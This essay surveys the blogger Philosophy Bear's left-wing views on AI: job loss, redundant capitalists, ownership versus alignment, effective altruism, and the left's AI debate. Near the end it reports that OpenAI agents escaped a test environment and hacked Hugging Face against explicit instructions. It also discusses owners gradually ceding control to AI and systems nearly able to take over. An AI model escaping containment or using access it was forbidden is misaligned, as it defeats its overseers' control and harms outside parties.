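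Philosophy Bear seems to differ most from the rationalists over free speech. In November 2025 they published the essay "Yes, speech is often violence or morally on par with it", with a subtitle that puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. Neither the title nor the subtitle mentions the rationalists, but many rationalists treat open debate as the best way to correct mistakes. In Alexander's hospital analogy, patients suffer when the owner suppresses an opinion, but if speech can injure people as badly as a blow, free speech may harm them too.

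A rationalist could accept this and still oppose censorship, because whoever decides which speech counts as violence will have their own interests. Leftists who distrust concentrated power should find that argument hard to dismiss.

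## How left politics should deal with AI safety culture

Most work on AI risk is about whether people will be able to control very capable machines. Philosophy Bear shares that worry, but because of their left-wing politics they also ask who will own the machines and what will happen to everyone else. In autumn 2025 they published a piece about jobs and another about the owners of capital. They have also suggested how the left should treat effective altruists, who fund and carry out much of the work on AI risk.

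### Job loss with or without a bubble

In October 2025 Philosophy Bear published a brief comment whose title says it is hard to see how AI doesn't lead to job loss "one way or another". It begins, "Either the massive investment in AI is a bubble, or it is not." Spelled out, the reasoning is probably this:

- If the investment is a bubble, it will burst, and the crash will put people out of work.
- If it is not a bubble, investors will make their money back because AI does work that companies now pay people to do, and those people will lose their jobs.
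- AI therefore leads to job loss in either case.

The argument is useful because nobody has to decide how good AI is before accepting it. But each half of it could fail.

If the investment is sound, its effect on jobs depends on where the profits come from. Cory Doctorow, quoted by Willison (2025), says AI companies promise investors that a boss will fire you, keep half of your salary and pay the other half to the AI company. If the profits come from there, job loss follows directly. But AI companies could also make money by helping workers produce more. For example, a firm's ten lawyers might draft 100 contracts a month before AI lets each of them draft twice as many. If lower prices then lead clients to order 150 contracts a month, the firm needs only seven or eight lawyers, but if clients order 250, it needs twelve or thirteen.

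Economists and technologists disagree about which outcome is more likely. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil traces much of the disagreement to different expectations about how quickly companies will adopt AI and how many new jobs it will create. People who expect slow adoption point to AI's mistakes and the difficulty of reorganising a business. Slow adoption would give workers time to retrain or retire, but it might also disappoint investors and turn a sound investment into a bubble.

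Suppose the AI boom is a bubble. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) warns that its collapse will hurt everyone, however it happens, and estimates that each of the big technology companies spends between $72 billion and $125 billion a year on chips and data centres. Worthington (2025), in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, a post to an Australian mailing list, expects a much milder crash, like a smaller dot-com crash, that mostly hurts investors. Some people would lose their jobs even in a mild crash, so Worthington's forecast limits Philosophy Bear's conclusion without refuting it. Governments could also reduce the harm by cutting interest rates or spending more, and many people might soon find work again. Doctorow is less hopeful. In a speech quoted by Transformer, he predicts that companies will replace good workers with "janky AI"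 and won't be able to find and rehire most of them when the AI disappears.

Both halves could also come true in turn. Many internet companies collapsed after 2000, but the internet kept spreading.

Philosophy Bear is almost certainly right if "job loss" means that some people will lose their jobs, but most new technologies have that effect. If it means that there will be fewer jobs overall, the argument needs a reason to think that new work won't replace the old.

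Studies from 2026 show little sign of general job loss so far. In *Russell's Teapot*, a paper very critical of the AI industry, Storm cites a survey of 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Germany. About 80% of the firms using generative AI reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

Young people have fared worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut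 hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

If AI is already reducing employment, it is probably doing so mainly because companies are hiring fewer beginners. This is evidence against the claim that mass unemployment has arrived, but weaker evidence against Philosophy Bear's prediction, which is about what happens when the investment boom ends, and the boom is still going.

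Philosophy Bear is cautious when someone's livelihood is at stake. A reader on a low income, whose parent had lost a computer networking job, asked how to prepare. Philosophy Bear suggested leaning towards work with a manual component, but warned that any prediction about safe jobs deserves "a grain of salt". They also told the reader to have courage, because tens of millions of others would face the same problems. They meant this as comfort, but it is also a reason to look for a political answer, since retraining won't let anyone escape a problem that affects nearly everybody.

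### When capital no longer needs capitalists

In November 2025 Philosophy Bear turned from workers to owners in "Capitalist strategy when capital doesn't need capitalists anymore". Philosophy Bear notes in the subtitle that many people have wondered about "the coming redundancy of labourers" but few about that of capitalists.

It matters to the left if labourers become redundant, because workers get much of their power from being needed. When dockers strike, ships wait in the harbour and the owners lose money every day, but the owners can ignore the strike if machines can unload the ships. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the EA Forum, applies this to society as a whole. It argues that AI able to replace human labour would weaken society's incentives to care about people and make those who already hold power more effective and harder to remove. A note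 added later says many readers misread the essay as mainly about inequality between people, when it was meant to be about humanity's position as a whole.

The same reasoning can apply to capitalists. Defenders of capitalism often say that owners do useful work, such as judging which projects deserve money and choosing competent managers. If AI could do all of this better than any person, a factory would run just as well without its owner. The owner would be left with a legal right to the profits, which has value only while courts and police enforce it.

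In the title, Philosophy Bear asks what capitalists would do if the economy no longer needed them. They might try to write stronger property rights into law, gain control of the government, or make sure the most powerful AI systems obey them personally. Socialists might find some hope in capitalists becoming redundant, because private ownership is harder to justify when the owners do nothing useful. But workers who had already become redundant could no longer strike to end private ownership. A capitalist with an obedient army of machines is in a much stronger position than an unemployed docker, even if the economy needs neither of them. So it would make sense for the left to settle who owns AI while employers still depend on human labour.

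Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers an unlikely but very harmful outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho thinks that fears of "malicious superintelligence and killer robots" have overshadowed such risks.

Rationalists have thought about this too. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander responds to an essay about a future ruled by an aristocracy of capitalists. He asks why the prediction might be wrong, how people could prevent it, and how a smart person could get into the aristocracy, adding, "So they can give to charity? Sure". A socialist would gladly discuss prevention but would object to treating membership of a ruling class as a matter for personal planning. Since rationalists already recognize that ownership matters, the left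 mainly contributes a readiness to change who owns things.

### Who commands the machine

Philosophy Bear's genie helps to separate this worry from the one about alignment. An alignment researcher asks whether an AI, like the genie, will do what the person instructing it really wants, and a socialist also asks who owns the AI.

Philosophy Bear's *The AI Control Problem in a wider intellectual context* quotes a definition under which a controlled AI system will "aid rather than harm" its creators. A system that put a million people out of work at its creators' request would meet that definition. Solving alignment could therefore make ownership more important, because the owner of a perfectly obedient machine could use it to watch employees or break a strike. But if nobody can control the machine, it hardly matters who owns it, since a superintelligence that ignored its owners would be no safer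 if a workers' cooperative owned it.

The two problems mostly call for different remedies. Alignment needs technical research and careful testing, while unequal ownership might call for higher taxes on capital, stronger unions or public ownership of AI companies. Slowing AI down could help with both by giving researchers more time to make the systems safe and voters more time to decide who should benefit from them.

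Philosophy Bear doesn't treat the worry about controlling AI as competing with the worry about who owns it. They support EA's work on AI and have encouraged a student to go into alignment research, and they also write about jobs and capitalists. But in their essay on the control problem, they don't discuss who owns AI or explain how the two worries fit together.

The idea of redundant capitalists suggests one connection between left politics and AI safety. Owners who leave their investment decisions to AI because it makes more money may slowly lose the ability to check what it is doing. Even if each decision to hand over control were sensible, and each system did exactly what its owner asked, nobody would end up in charge. Public ownership wouldn't prevent this by itself, since a government might hand over its decisions for the same reason.

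### Fighting for a slice of the movement

After judging EA favourably, Philosophy Bear questioned the value of such verdicts. They wrote that with almost any "ambiguous space", it is better to ask how the left can "fight for our slice" of it than whether it is good or bad. They were "much more interested in strategies for reaching out to EAs" than in judging the movement's politics in the abstract, but didn't say what those strategies might be.

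There is a good case for this approach. A movement's politics can change when different people join it, and a general verdict is not much use for a group that includes both malaria charities and utilitarian futurists. Many effective altruists already accept that they owe something to distant strangers. That probably makes them easier to persuade that a fair society shouldn't depend on the generosity of the rich.

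The alternative is often to drive people away. According to Transformer, the business professor Ethan Mollick said he would post less about AI on Bluesky, a social network popular with the left, because the subject was so fraught there, and a left-wing journalist replied, "Maybe we can chase him off the goddamn earth too." Someone who gets that response is unlikely to return to discuss ideas such as public ownership.

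Many people on the left would still advise against Philosophy Bear's approach. Some fear that the left would absorb the movement's ideas instead of changing them. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble, not the apocalypse*, for example, criticises the socialist US senator Bernie Sanders for "flirtations with an AI doom-monger" and for believing that chatbots could replace tens of millions of workers. On this view, even politicians who distrust the technology industry have accepted its claim that AI is about to transform everything, which distracts them from a dangerous financial bubble.

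AI's recent progress has weakened this objection by making it much harder to argue that people worry about AI only because the industry has fooled them. But the warning about a bubble may still be right, because AI companies' shares could be overpriced even if their products are very capable.

Money is a more serious obstacle. In *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Jacob Davis complains that money from effective altruists increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Jacobin also reports that the EA fundraising body Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud after running the trading firm Alameda Research. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres expects a sale of shares in Anthropic to bring the movement billions of dollars more. Torres is hardly neutral,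 calling EA a "dangerous cult", but the point about money doesn't depend on the insult. A researcher whose salary comes from an AI fortune may hesitate to propose taking that fortune into public ownership, much as a union would struggle to bargain with an employer who paid its officials.

Philosophy Bear's approach can partly avoid this problem because people can try to persuade effective altruists without joining their organisations or taking their money. These outsiders would have less say over how the movement spends its funds, but they could speak more freely.

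Others on the left object that worrying about distant catastrophes draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged armies and health services to use it before it is ready, and that people who don't know the technology well are more likely to trust its mistakes. These present harms deserve effort, but they are a poor reason to ignore future ones. Requiring companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them could protect hospital patients now and help protect the wider public from future harms.

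### The left's dispute over taking AI seriously

Philosophy Bear's essays are part of a wider debate about whether the left has misjudged AI. In Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans accused left-wing intellectuals of dismissing AI much as conservatives once dismissed climate change. Kagan-Kans found it especially odd that they believe both that bosses are replacing workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. Philosophy Bear's argument offers a way around this inconsistency, because people can prepare for job losses whether or not they think AI is a bubble.

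The technology journalist Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that most Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, and that left-wing arguments about jobs, energy and artists' rights are a large part of the reason. Merchant pointed to the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to stop executives from using AI to undermine their jobs, and won wide public support. Merchant does not think AI is useless, and said in a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that there was little dispute that AI can write code.

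Events in 2026 support part of Merchant's case. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of the year, about as many as in all of 2025, according to a count cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. In a poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), 49% of respondents supported a moratorium on new data centres and 16% opposed one. New York later became the first state to impose a moratorium, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

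The left can't take all the credit, since Steve Bannon and others on the right also attack AI as a threat to working people. A campaign against data centres also doesn't settle what to do about existing AI systems. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy found Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but still mostly agreed that the left risks losing the political battle over AI.

Some socialists had made the same complaint as Kagan-Kans. In a LessWrong post, *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the left was giving up a chance to shape AI by not engaging with it seriously. Lovely compared the present to the drafting of a constitution by "unelected techno-capitalists". Lovely's friends on the left liked to say that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, but Lovely did not find this reassuring.

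In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) goes further than Lovely. Villarreal accepts that there is an AI bubble but argues that current methods are on track to produce artificial general intelligence "with all the associated risks", and that its arrival will begin a new phase of class struggle.

Philosophy Bear is closest to these writers, and *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) may be the most practical version of their position. Phillips wants unions and government regulation to work together against AI's dangers, and warns the left not to dismiss whistleblowers as "tech bros". Phillips wrote it after a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, despite explicit instructions to stay off the web. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI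 and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict safety rules.

Unions might also help to win a lasting ban. Some philosophers have proposed that people worried about extinction should build on the unrest that rapid automation is likely to cause, instead of waiting for an AI accident to frighten governments into acting. They argue that workers who lose their jobs in many countries at once could put enough pressure on governments to make an international ban enforceable. Organised labour would then be the main force behind the ban, so the left would have a much larger role than it would as a minor partner in someone else's movement.

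The unrest could come too late. In a LessWrong discussion on *yams's Shortform*, one participant considered a case in which governments pause AI only after systems almost capable of taking over the world have caused massive job losses. The participant argued that such a pause would fail if research on algorithms continued, because better algorithms would let people build a dangerous system with less computing power. According to the discussion, this argument assumes that a pause will most likely come only in response to unemployment, and that an AI capable of causing enough of it would be very close to automating AI research.

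Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to take the objection seriously. AI systems can already complete many software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, while most firms that use AI report no effect on employment. If research keeps moving faster than layoffs, unions and people worried about AI risk will have to win restrictions before most workers feel threatened.
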